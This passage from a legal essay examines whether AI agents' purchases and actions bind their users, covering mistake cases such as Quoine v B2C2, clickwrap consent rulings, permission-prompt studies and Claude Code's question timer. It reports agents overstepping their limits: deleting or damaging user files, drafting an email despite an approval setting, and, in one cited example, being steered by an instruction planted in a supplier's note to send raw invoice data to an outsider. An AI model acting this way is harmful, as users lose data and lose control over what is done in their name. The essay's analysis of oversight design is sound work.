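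The seller refused to deliver, and the friends sued. They said they had thought the price was just a good deal, but their own messages suggested otherwise. The friend who told the first buyer about the offer had written that he thought it was a "wrong posted price". The buyer replied, "damn don't tell me they realised their error already", then ordered 100 printers. Another buyer, a lawyer, sent one of the others research on what companies had done after similar errors. Several had looked up the printer's normal price, which they needed to estimate their profit.

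The High Court held that the contracts were void, and the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed in 2005 but narrowed the rule. A contract is void at common law if one party actually knew that the other was mistaken about a fundamental term, such as the price. A court can infer this knowledge from what a reasonable person would have realized, and deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowing. If a party only should have known, the contract isn't void, but a court can set it aside under equity, a more flexible body of rules. It can do so only if the party also behaved improperly, for example by keeping quiet about a suspected mistake.

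Whether a contract is void or is set aside in equity matters to third parties. Nobody can acquire rights under a void contract, so someone who had bought one of the printers from the friends in good faith could have lost it. A court that sets a contract aside in equity can protect such a buyer.

The seller's automated confirmations made little difference because it was the buyers' knowledge that mattered, and the buyers were awake and typing messages that could later be read in court. If each had instead left a shopping program running overnight with instructions to buy anything far below its usual price, there would have been no such messages.

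### Trades at 250 times the market price

In the Singapore Court of Appeal case *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), both sides used programs. Quoine ran an exchange where customers traded cryptocurrencies, and its own program placed most of the standing orders that kept the market supplied. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update that program. As a result, the program could no longer fetch prices from other exchanges and stopped placing new orders for ether against bitcoin.

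By April 19, few orders were left. Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine, and the exchange's system valued their positions using the remaining orders. This valuation wrongly indicated that they might be unable to repay, so the system automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost all of its trading software. The software normally calculated its prices from other orders on the exchange, but Boonen had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that it could keep running when there were too few orders to use. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin in 13 trades at or just under that price. At the market rate of about 0.04, it would have received about 12 bitcoin.

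Quoine canceled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term that made completed orders irreversible. Quoine had posted a notice allowing it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but hadn't properly made it part of the contract. So it argued that the two customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 should have known.

Four of the five judges rejected this argument. They held first that the customers hadn't been mistaken about a term of the contracts. Their orders were to buy at the best available price, and the programs did so. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but a mistake about the circumstances of a deal doesn't make it void at common law.

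The majority then considered what would follow if the mistake did count. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. It could do only what Boonen had programmed, so the relevant knowledge was his. The judges asked whether he had written the program knowing, or with reason to know, that only a mistaken party would ever accept its offer, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that.

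The relevant period for knowledge ran from the programming until the contract was made. If Boonen, or whoever was running the software, had learned of the breakdown on April 18 and left the program on to profit from it, that knowledge would have counted. But he didn't know about the breakdown, hadn't considered the customers who traded with borrowed money, and thought trades at the fallback price were unlikely. He had also cut that price twice, from a very high figure to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. The next morning he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought the email came too late to show what he knew before the trades, and that someone who had planned to exploit such an error would hardly have reacted that way.

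Lord Mance, dissenting, agreed that the contracts weren't void at common law but would have let Quoine cancel them in equity. He thought a court should ask what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the actual trades and market conditions, because it made little sense to ask what a programmer had foreseen months earlier. In his view, any reasonable trader would have recognized a fundamental error at once, as Boonen did. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote, and he reasoned that people who use them don't accept every result of an obvious malfunction.

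The majority's best reply is that both sides had chosen to trade without reviewing each deal, and neither had bargained for a chance to reconsider. Undoing trades can also hurt others. Before the reversal, B2C2's software had already used nine other exchanges to sell nearly a third of the bitcoin. Lord Mance would have refused relief where it would harm innocent third parties, though nobody had argued that these sales ruled out relief here. His approach seems fairer in a case this extreme, but the majority's is more predictable, which matters more when a price is merely surprising.

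### When no programmer foresaw the choice

The majority's test depends on a connection between the programmer's mind and the program's output. The software offered the number 10 because Boonen had chosen it. The law firm Kingsley Napley, commenting on the trial decision, suggested that the case would have been much harder if the software had set its own price limits. The trial judge had expected the law to develop for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

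A language model breaks this connection, because its engineers would almost always know nothing about Ana's trip or the airline's fare rules.

Suppose the airline accidentally lists a $4,000 business-class seat for $40. While Ana is asleep, her agent finds the seat, records in its log that the price is probably an error and may soon disappear, and buys it. The log entry resembles the printer buyers' messages, but no person believed the price was an error when the agent bought the seat. On a strict reading of the majority's test, Ana keeps the $40 seat, though she would lose it if she had written the same words herself.

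A court could treat Ana as the programmer, since her instruction was the last human input. This would work if she had told the agent to look for pricing errors, because she would have intended to exploit other people's mistakes, but not if she had asked only for a cheap flight. A court could also treat her as knowing whatever the agent recorded, as it might with a human assistant. That would prevent her from profiting through the agent, but it would make her responsible for knowing everything in a log she may never read.

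Lord Mance's test is easier to apply to AI agents because it doesn't require finding a mind behind the purchase. A reasonable traveler who saw a $4,000 seat for $40 would suspect an error, whatever the agent's engineers had foreseen. But the test would need a high threshold, because airlines discount seats, and a seller shouldn't be able to cancel every purchase it later decides was too cheap.

The programmer test is still useful where a designer intended to exploit errors. If the airline's engineers had designed the fare page to make agents misread non-refundable fares as refundable, they would have had the kind of knowledge the majority was looking for.

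### Article 8 of the Model Law

The Model Law on Automated Contracting includes an optional rule on unexpected actions, for countries that want one. Article 7 can attribute even an unexpected action to the user, but article 8 limits when the other party can rely on it. The other party can't do so if both of these conditions hold:

- The user "could not reasonably have expected the action".
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user didn't expect it.

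UNCITRAL's official guide explains that a user normally bears the risk of what her system does, and that article 8 softens this principle. The article covers surprising results from a system that works as designed, as well as programming errors, transmission errors and interference by outsiders. It therefore covers an agent's misreading, unlike paragraph (2) of section 10, and could also cover a bad interaction between two systems. It doesn't cover human input errors, which the guide leaves to article 14 of the Convention.

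The first condition is objective. A court considers the type of transaction, trade customs, past dealings and perhaps what the user had been told about the system. According to the guide, the drafters had in mind outcomes that the user would have refused, or accepted only on fundamentally different terms, if she had known of them from the start.

This condition may become harder to meet as people learn how often agents err, because an airline could argue that anyone who uses an AI agent should expect mistakes. The better reading is that the user must have been able to expect this particular action, since the guide refers to the circumstances of "the particular action at the time that it is carried out". A user who knows that agents sometimes misread pages doesn't necessarily expect one to buy a non-refundable ticket.

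If both conditions hold, the other party can no longer assert the legal consequences of the action. A court could find that there was no contract, or that a particular term wasn't part of it. But the parties can agree otherwise, so an airline could exclude article 8 in its terms, though it couldn't exclude Ana's right under section 10(2).

Article 8 might not have changed the result in *Quoine*. The two customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price. But under the guide, the second condition depends on what a reasonable person "in the same situation" would have known. That test favors the majority if the person is unaware of the trades as the software makes them, as B2C2's staff were, and Lord Mance if the person can see the price and the market.

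### Resolving the Lisbon error

In the error version of Ana's purchase, either her agent misread the fare rules or the airline's website misstated them. Suppose in the second case the site offered a refundable ticket for $390, and the agent saw no sign of the true terms before it paid.

| Rule | The agent misread correct terms | The airline misstated the terms |
|---|---|---|
| UETA section 10(1) | Ana can avoid the order only if she and the airline had agreed on a check that she followed, the airline skipped, and would have caught the error. | The same condition applies. |
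| UETA section 10(2) | No help, because no individual made the error. | No help, for the same reason. |
| US law of mistake, under section 10(3) | The purchase probably stands, because the airline had no reason to suspect an error. | The airline is probably held to the $390 refundable ticket, because Ana's side had no reason to suspect one. |
| Convention article 14 | No help, even if her employer had bought the ticket for business. | No help. |
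| *Quoine* majority | The purchase stands, unless the airline designed the page to exploit such errors. | The airline can't escape its displayed terms, because nobody on Ana's side knew they were wrong. |
| Lord Mance's test | The purchase stands, because a $460 non-refundable ticket looks ordinary. | The displayed terms stand, because a $390 refundable fare looks plausible. |
| Model Law article 8 | The purchase stands, because the airline couldn't be expected to know that Ana didn't expect it. | Ana can rely on the displayed terms, because she couldn't be expected to know that the airline didn't expect them. |

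If the airline misstated the terms, Ana can hold it to the offer her agent accepted and claim back the extra $70, so she has little need to plead a mistake of her own. Her position is weaker if a final page showed the correct price and refund terms and the agent continued anyway, because the agent then made the last error.

When the agent misread correct terms, Ana has a weak case under most of the rules because nothing about the order looked wrong. If the agent had confused two currencies and paid $46,000 for the same economy seat, she would have a good case under Lord Mance's test, under article 8 and probably under the American rule. She would also have a much better case over the $460 ticket if the order had stated that she wanted a refundable fare of at most $400, because the airline would then have had reason to know of the error, even without an agreed check. Otherwise she will probably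 have to accept the ticket and try to recover the loss from her agent's provider.

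## Does clicking "approve" count as consent?

In another version of the Lisbon purchase, Ana's agent found the $460 non-refundable ticket, showed her the price and terms, and asked whether to buy it. She clicked "approve" without reading and noticed the terms a week later. Her click may be poor evidence of what she wanted, because people approve nearly every request an agent's software shows them. It still looks like better evidence of authorization than anything in the other versions, because there is a record of her approving this exact ticket.

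### The test for online assent

US courts have long had to decide when a click on a website creates a contract. They look for assent, an outward sign of agreement.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), a marketing company had offered gift cards and free samples to people who filled in forms on its websites. Stephanie Hernandez saw a box containing her zip code and a large green button reading "This is correct, Continue! >>". Between the two, in tiny gray type, was a sentence saying that she agreed to terms that included mandatory arbitration. When she and another user sued over unwanted calls and texts, the company tried to send the case to arbitration, and the court refused. Unless a company can prove that the user actually knew of the terms, it has to establish two things:

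1. The website gave "reasonably conspicuous notice" of the terms.
2. The user took some action, such as clicking a button, that unambiguously showed agreement to them.

A reasonably prudent internet user could easily have missed the gray sentence, so it wasn't conspicuous. Nothing on the page told users that "Continue" meant accepting the terms, so the click wasn't an unambiguous sign of agreement. The court relied on the general rule of contract law that conduct counts as agreement only if the person means to engage in it and knows, or has reason to know, that the other side may infer agreement from it.

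The Ninth Circuit's *Chabolla v. ClassPass Inc* (2025) shows how strict this test can be. Katherine Chabolla bought a trial fitness subscription by clicking through three screens, each with a link to the company's terms. The notice on the first screen correctly stated that clicking "Continue" meant agreeing, but it was in small gray type below a Facebook button that she had no reason to use. The second notice said "By signing up you agree", but the only button read "Continue". The third said "I agree to the Terms of Use" above a button reading "Redeem now". Two of the three judges held that she had never agreed to the terms, and that the company couldn't combine the clear wording of one screen with the better placement of another.

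The test requires only a clear opportunity to read, followed by a clear act, so the user doesn't have to read anything. Courts routinely enforce "clickwrap" agreements, in which the user ticks a box saying "I agree" after the website presents its terms. Ana's click distinguishes her from the employee in a case reported by Ballard Spahr (2026). His employer had emailed him an agreement, but it didn't bind him because the records didn't show that he had opened the messages or clicked anything.

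It is hard to predict how strictly courts will apply the test. Judge Bybee, dissenting in *Chabolla*, warned that tiny differences between websites would produce opposite results, and Goldman, in *The Ninth Circuit's Flood of TOS Formation Cases*, thinks later decisions have proved him right. In *Godun v. JustAnswer* (2025), the Ninth Circuit again found no contract. But Goldman reports in *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?* that a lower court, in a different lawsuit, has since held that ClassPass did form a contract with users. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit partly upheld and partly reversed a ruling on whether customers of the alarm company SimpliSafe had accepted its terms.

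### A prompt the user can't interpret

These decisions concern arbitration clauses, so they apply to permission prompts only by analogy. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one such prompt. A user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. Codex displayed a chain of shell commands that would check whether the file existed, replace the word and search the result, and asked, "Would you like to run the following command?" The command was harmless, but someone who can't read shell code couldn't have told it from one that erased the file.

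The prompt is conspicuous. The agent pauses until the user answers, so nobody could miss it as Hernandez missed the gray sentence. But under *Berman*, the user must have notice of the terms that will bind them. In a contract, those terms are written in ordinary language. The closest equivalent here is what the command will do, and the prompt doesn't state that.

Courts do hold people to legal terms they don't understand, as a provider could point out, but those terms are at least all in the document, and the customer can show it to a friend or a lawyer. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine. Approving it authorizes whatever code is in "setup.py", but the prompt shows none of that code. Even an expert would have to open the file to know what she was approving.

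The Ninth Circuit also measures notice by the standard of a reasonably prudent user, not an expert. A professional programmer might count as having adequate notice of a short, familiar command, but Ana, who uses her agent to book flights, would not.

The user clearly agreed to run the command, because the prompt stated that clicking "yes" would run it. The prompt didn't state that she was also accepting the consequences or taking responsibility for any damage. If the provider's terms of service give every approval that effect, the prompt has much the same defect as the "Redeem now" button. It's doubtful that she agreed to lose the file.

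### How people answer prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. These rates alone don't show that people are careless with prompts, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of them if 97% of the requested commands were safe and useful. Users also have more to disagree with in a plan, and may reject a safe one because they prefer a different approach. Still, the plan rejections show that users are willing to say no to an agent.

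To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had nothing of their own to lose. That gave them a reason to click through and finish, and they might have looked harder at a command aimed at their own files. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. The experiment is good evidence that a prompt doesn't by itself make people stop and think. It doesn't establish that 86% of users would approve a dangerous command on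 their own computers. It is even weaker evidence that as many travelers would approve the wrong ticket with their own money, because a wrong price is much easier to recognize than a dangerous command.

The decline over a session is consistent with clicking becoming a habit. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start, and Anthropic doesn't report choosing the moment of the test at random. The company published these figures to support moving users to automated review, so it had an interest in showing how badly manual approval can work.

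People describe their own habits more favorably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

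The volunteers came partly from the researchers' own contacts and from online forums, and nobody checked their answers against their behavior. The 47.7% and the 13.6% aren't directly comparable, since they come from different people doing different work. Both figures could be accurate, because someone can read a command carefully and still not understand what it does. Another interviewee approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did something else.

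In the survey, 76.6% of respondents also said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. If they do, people may be ignoring the prompts that matter least. This is hard to reconcile with an experiment that Salerno and colleagues cite, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

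Reports of real damage avoid the problem of artificial stakes. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, mostly from the issue pages of software projects. They excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labeled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290 using the same definitions, and then reviewed the agent's labels.

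Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the agent acted under automatic approval, often because the user had switched the prompts off. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't tell the user what they needed to know. People rarely post about prompts that worked, so the study can't measure how often approval fails, but it does show that an uninformative prompt can lead to losses. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage in the study couldn't be fully repaired.

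Users can't easily choose something better. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The commercial agents tended to offer either frequent prompts or an automated reviewer that users could barely see or control. In one test, Claude's chatbot created a draft email without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". The researchers couldn't inspect the companies' internal systems, and the products have probably changed since. They worry that a product built around prompts can give users the "appearance" of control but little actual control.

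### The case for holding people to their clicks

On one view, a click binds whoever makes it, whether or not she was paying attention.

1. Other people can see that she clicked, but not whether she read the screen.
2. She knows that they will take the click as agreement and act on it.
3. If she could escape by proving that she hadn't read the screen, nobody could safely act on an approval, and careless users would have a way out that careful users lack.
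4. So the click should count, whatever was in her mind.

Judge Bybee's dissent raises a similar concern about predictability. He wrote that the court had already approved nearly identical wording on other companies' websites, and that businesses can't design their sites around its decisions if they can't predict how it will rule on the next one. Chabolla had also typed in her card number and knew what the subscription would cost.

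The obvious objection is that the people relying on the click know how little attention users give it. A provider whose users approve 97% of requests can hardly say it assumed they had studied each one.

The best reply is that courts enforce clickwrap agreements even though businesses have always known that customers don't read standard terms. The customer saves time by agreeing without reading the terms or claiming to have read them, and she accepts the risk that she won't like them. The law of ratification, discussed earlier, takes the same approach to someone who approves a purchase knowing that she lacks some of the facts, and Ana certainly knew that she hadn't read the screen.

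### The case for discounting an uninformed click

The opposing view holds that a habitual and uninformed click authorizes little, but only between a user and her provider. It doesn't let users back out of transactions with merchants.

Actual authority depends on what a reasonable person in the agent's position would believe the user wants. Approval is normally excellent evidence of that. But if people approve nearly everything, an approval is weak evidence of what this user wants. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% approved a command that nobody should want to run, not far below the 97% approval rate in ordinary use. The provider is best placed to know how little an approval shows, because it has the approval rates.

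The provider also decides how many prompts to show, how to word them and what to call the buttons. The Ninth Circuit used the same reasoning in *Berman*, where it put the burden of giving clear notice on website owners because they control the design. A company that asks a user 200 questions in an afternoon, in a notation she can't read, has caused most of her inattention.

A provider would object that it can do no more than ask for approval. If clicking "approve" doesn't count as consent, users can keep every purchase that turns out well and blame the approval prompt for the others.

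This is a serious problem, but the provider can ask less often and in plainer words, and it can test whether people notice when something is wrong, as Anthropic did. The free option also disappears if the discount depends on the prompt rather than the user's state of mind. A court or an arbitrator can look at a saved copy of the screen and decide whether an ordinary user would have understood it, without relying on this user's account of whether she read it.

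### Ana's unread screen

Ana has almost no argument against the airline. The screen stated the price and terms plainly, next to a button whose meaning was clear, which would satisfy even the majority in *Chabolla*.

However, the reliance argument helps the airline less than it first appears to, because the airline usually sees only the completed order and not Ana's click. The click matters to the airline mainly later, as proof that Ana herself approved the purchase. An airline can say it relied on the click only if it received a record of her approval with the order.

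Her claim against the provider is more difficult, because she had told the agent to buy a refundable ticket for at most $400. A user can change her instructions, and saying yes to a specific ticket is a normal way to do it. If a human assistant had told Ana that the only ticket left was $460 and nonrefundable, and asked whether to buy it, her yes would have given him authority even if she was reading her email at the time. His position would be weaker if he had asked her forty trivial questions that morning, could see that she had stopped listening, and mentioned the ticket in the same tone as everything else.

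So the answer depends on what the screen showed. If it showed that the ticket was $60 over her limit and not refundable, she authorized the purchase, and the provider did what it reasonably could. If it showed the correct price and terms but not that they broke her limits, she probably still authorized it, because she knew her own budget and could have checked both facts in a few seconds. The provider's case would be weaker if this was the fiftieth prompt of the session. If the screen showed only the name of a payment tool and an order number, the click added very little to her original instruction, which should still govern.

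On these facts, holding people to their clicks is right for the airline and, more narrowly, for the provider. The view that an uninformed click authorizes little is much more persuasive for the shell command, where being careful would not have helped the user.

### What a better prompt would show

Even an approval prompt in plain words can leave out the important fact. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, and the file name looks innocent. The request is forbidden only because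 the agent put the raw rows in the file several steps earlier.

They propose that an approval screen should do four things:

- repeat the user's original restriction in her own words
- show the exact action that will run, taken from the system's records and not from the agent's description
- state the combined effect of this action and the earlier steps in one sentence
- link that sentence to the records that support it, and show any gaps in them

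In the invoice case, the screen would show that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. It would leave the user to judge whether this is a violation.

The researchers tested the design on 80 unpaid volunteers, divided equally among four screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's restrictions.

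| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Unsafe share of all approvals | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 37.5% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 32.5% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 27.1% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 22.0% | 33.2 seconds |

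The unsafe share, calculated from the researchers' counts, roughly measures how well approvals separate safe requests from unsafe ones. Half of the requests were unsafe, so approving them without regard to safety would leave the share at 50%. With a conventional prompt, it fell only to 37.5%. The share would be far lower on every screen in everyday use, where unsafe requests are much rarer.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but this benefit is uncertain because the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either of the two fullest screens. Volunteers who expect trouble in half the requests are probably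 more alert than a user who meets it once a month.

The better screens also took at least twice as long as the conventional prompt. Someone facing dozens of them a day would probably start skimming, so more informative prompts also need to be rarer. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that lets an agent work on files freely but holds its changes until the user reviews them. It interrupts her only for access she can't undo, such as reading a password. On 112 routine tasks, this reduced interruptions without lowering the success rate. A ticket purchase is harder to hold back this way, unless the airline will reserve the fare while Ana decides.

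The facts behind a purchase can also change after the user approves it. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) presents a system that ties each confirmation to the displayed action and its consequences as they stood at that moment. The system records what the user has permitted, what trusted sources report (such as the current fare), and what follows from the two. When a fact changes, the system cancels only the permissions that depended on that fact.

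Under this system, Ana's limit would work like a small calculation. A payment is authorized if the product of three factors is 1, where each factor is 1 if true and 0 if false:

authorized = price is current × price is within the limit × limit is still in force

At a fare of $390, all three values are 1. If the fare rises to $460 before the agent pays, the payment exceeds Ana's $400 limit once the software updates the price, and the software has to ask whether she will raise the limit by $60. It doesn't ask again about the destination or the dates, because her permission for those still stands. If there were two passengers, changing one person's date would leave the other's booking approved.

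An agent should get separate confirmation for some consequences, even when the price is within the limit. In one of the researchers' examples, a traveler pays for a $348 flight with a $500 non-refundable certificate and loses the remaining $152. Agreeing to the fare doesn't mean agreeing to that loss. By the same reasoning, Ana's agent should have asked her separately about giving up her right to a refund, instead of just showing that term next to the price.

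In simulated airline and retail tasks, the system made all three tested models safer. Those tests measured whether the agent had a valid confirmation, not whether anyone had read it, and Ana could click through this screen as easily as the last one. But the software would record the price and terms shown when she clicked, so she and the provider would not have to argue about what the screen said.

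## Standing permissions, silence and approval by another model

An agent takes many actions without showing the user an approval screen, and improving the screen doesn't help with those. Instead of asking her to approve the particular action, the agent may rely on permission she gave in advance, her silence after a question, or her acceptance of a mode in which a second model approves actions.

### A password that lasted an hour

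In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, sued Amazon over children's games in its app store. Children could buy virtual coins, stars and acorns in the games, and Amazon charged real money to a parent's account. The FTC alleged that when Amazon introduced these purchases in November 2011, it didn't require a password for them.

*Federal Court Finds Amazon Liable for Kids' In-App Purchases*, an account of the case by the law firm Kelley Drye, describes the later rules. From February 2013, Amazon asked for a password more often, but only for a purchase over $20, for a second purchase within five minutes of the first, or when the parent had turned on parental controls. Entering the password often authorized further purchases for the next hour, which the prompt didn't mention, so a parent who approved one small purchase and handed back the tablet could unknowingly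 pay for others.

In April 2016, in *FTC v. Amazon*, a federal court in Washington State held that Amazon's practice of billing parents for in-app charges without their permission was unfair. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC quotes the court as saying that "billing customers without permission causes injury", even if the company deceived nobody. Amazon's generous refunds didn't cure the injury, because many customers probably never noticed the charges and the others had to spend time getting their money back. Parents also couldn't reasonably have avoided the charges, because they didn't know an app labeled "FREE" could produce them.

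The parent had opened an Amazon account with a stored card, had perhaps downloaded the game, and had sometimes typed a password for an earlier charge. Amazon could point to these actions as signs of consent, but on the court's reasoning they did not cover the later charges, because the parent had no good way to know that they would.

Amazon also argued that customers like a smooth experience. The court replied that asking for consent is compatible with one, and that a clear request at the start might even be smoother than Amazon's unpredictable password prompts. The ruling therefore does not rule out permission in advance, provided the customer can see what it covers. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, the court denied the FTC an injunction because Amazon had used its prompts since June 2014 to tell customers about the charges and the scope of their consent. The case ended about a year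 after the ruling, with Amazon due to refund up to $70 million.

The decision concerned unfair billing, not what a parent had authorized under contract or agency law, so it applies to AI agents only by analogy. But the analogy is close, because agent software also tends to treat one approval as covering many actions.

### "Always allow"

A permission prompt in a coding agent typically lets the user answer yes, answer no, or stop being asked about commands of that kind. Users can also write their own rules that let commands run without a prompt. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule for some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). It reports that 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% had rules covering a whole programming language, such as any command that starts Python. These rules have much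 the same effect in practice, because a Python program can do almost anything its user can. If these are all shares of active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

In addition, 62% of users had switched prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

A narrow rule can be good evidence of authorization. Someone who always allows a code formatter, which tidies a program's layout, has approved actions that hardly differ from one another. A rule that always allows Python covers actions that share only a language, and taken literally it includes a script that deletes the user's photographs. Most people who write such a rule want fewer interruptions, and a reasonable recipient would interpret it that way rather than as permission for anything written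 in Python.

Anthropic also seems to treat broad standing permissions as weak evidence of authorization. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* observes that many users set up blanket rules for convenience, and auto mode sets aside the broadest ones while keeping the narrow ones. A provider that discounts broad rules in its own product could hardly argue that a user who allowed Python had authorized whatever a Python script went on to do.

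The same problem would arise with purchases. Suppose Ana clicks "always allow flights up to $400" while booking a trip to Lisbon. The following week, her agent finds three conference invitations in her email and buys a $390 ticket for each. Every purchase is within the rule, but she didn't ask for any of them. The rule meant the agent didn't have to ask her about the price of a flight she wanted, but it's hard to read it as a request for more flights. If she had then asked the agent to book travel for all three conferences, the rule and the request together would probably have authorized the tickets.

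The scope of a standing permission can also change after the user grants it. Claude Code's release notes (Anthropic, 2026) show that on May 1 the company extended the option for skipping prompts to cover changes to several previously protected folders and configuration files. On July 14, it narrowed the option so that some catastrophic deletions would prompt the user even when hidden inside a more complicated command. A user who switched prompts off in April consented to the option as it stood then. The May update is weak evidence that she agreed to the wider version, since she may never have read about it.

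### When silence counts as acceptance

Contract law generally does not treat silence as acceptance, because silence normally doesn't show assent. LibreTexts' *The Acceptance*, a chapter of a business-law textbook, quotes the usual definition of acceptance as "a manifestation of assent" made in a manner the offer invites or requires. If silence were enough, a seller could bind strangers by sending them offers and waiting.

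Section 69 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts recognizes three exceptions, as Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Exceptions* (2016) explains:

- The person takes the benefit of services that she could have refused, knowing or having reason to know that the other side expected payment. A homeowner who watches a carpenter repair her porch after he has offered to do it for a price is an example.
- The offer states that no reply is needed, and the person stays silent intending to accept.
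- Because of past dealings, it's reasonable to expect her to speak up if she doesn't want to accept.

The second exception requires a real intention to accept, so the other side can't create a contract just by announcing that silence means yes. In *Sec 91a Silent Inaction With Intent To Accept*, part of a treatise on contracts, Williston points out that silence remains ambiguous even after such an announcement, since people fail to reply for many reasons.

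*Cole-McIntyre-Norfleet Co. v. Holloway* shows how much it can take for silence to bind someone. A company sent out a salesman to collect orders, and a buyer ordered meal through him. The company rejected the order but didn't tell the buyer, even though the salesman had a chance to do so every week and the company could have written or wired on any day. The court treated this unreasonable delay as acceptance.

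### The sixty-second question

Besides permission prompts, Claude Code has a tool called AskUserQuestion, which lets the agent ask the user a multiple-choice question in the middle of a task. *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK*, a nocode.tech opinion piece based on a developer's examination of the program's code, reports that a version released on July 1, 2026 added a 60-second timer to these questions. If the user didn't respond in time, the model received a message that she might be away and that it should "proceed using your best judgment". A countdown appeared only for the last 20 seconds. If she had answered part of a longer question, the software submitted the partial answer and the model guessed the rest.

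The release notes for July 1 and 2 don't mention the timer. A user complained on the project's issue tracker on July 2, and the complaint drew 384 approving reactions. The next day, Anthropic released a version in which the questions "no longer auto-continue by default", though users can still turn the timer on.

The timer never applied to permission prompts or to approvals of the agent's plans, so the title of the nocode.tech article overstates what happened. But as nocode.tech points out, if a user had switched permission prompts off, the agent would stop only to ask a question. According to Anthropic's June figures, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

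Thariq, the Anthropic engineer who made the change, apologized and said it should have been opt-in and listed in the release notes. He made it in response to complaints that questions were blocking long jobs. He hadn't designed the question tool as a safety gate, though some users had come to treat it as one. Some of them sympathized with his aim because they had left the agent to work for hours and returned to find that it had stopped early on to ask a question.

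None of the exceptions in section 69 fits the original timer. The user hadn't knowingly taken a benefit when the minute ran out, and the feature was too new for there to be any past dealings. For the first 40 seconds, nothing on the screen told her that silence would have any effect. Even during the countdown, she might have been out of the room or still thinking. One user complains in a blog post, *make claude code wait for your answer again*, that sixty seconds is too little time to think.

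Agency law gives a more precise answer, because the agent was already working under an instruction. A representative who asks his principal a question and gets no reply has the same authority as before. If Ana has told her agent to design a web page and it asks whether she prefers blue or green, she has probably already left that choice to the agent, so it can pick one if she doesn't reply. If it asks whether it may also delete the old site, her silence doesn't give it permission, and her original instruction never mentioned deletion.

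An unanswered question is hardest to handle when it is about what the instruction meant. Suppose Ana says "put the new version up", the agent asks whether she means the test site or the live one, and she hasn't replied after a minute. Acting on either reading would normally be authorized if the reading was reasonable, as with "next Friday". But an agent that has asked has recognized the ambiguity, and it can wait. Updating the live site could break it for every customer, so it's hard to call that guess reasonable after only a minute. Choosing the test site would be much easier to defend.

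A commenter in the discussion where Thariq posted similarly divided questions into those about permission, missing information and preference, and argued that the three kinds shouldn't share one timeout. Separate timeouts would help, provided the software could tell the kinds apart.

*I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* (Tsukuboshi, 2026) describes an optional timer that accepts whichever answer is selected when time runs out. A user who enables this timer herself has decided in advance what her silence will mean, so her later silence only triggers a standing permission. If she enables it for overnight work, she has probably accepted that the agent will sometimes take an option she wouldn't have chosen, but it isn't clear that her permission covers options outside the task.

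Other coding agents have used similar timers. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions* (Mercer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex could automatically answer a planning question after 60 seconds, and that at the end of July users were still asking for a setting to disable this.

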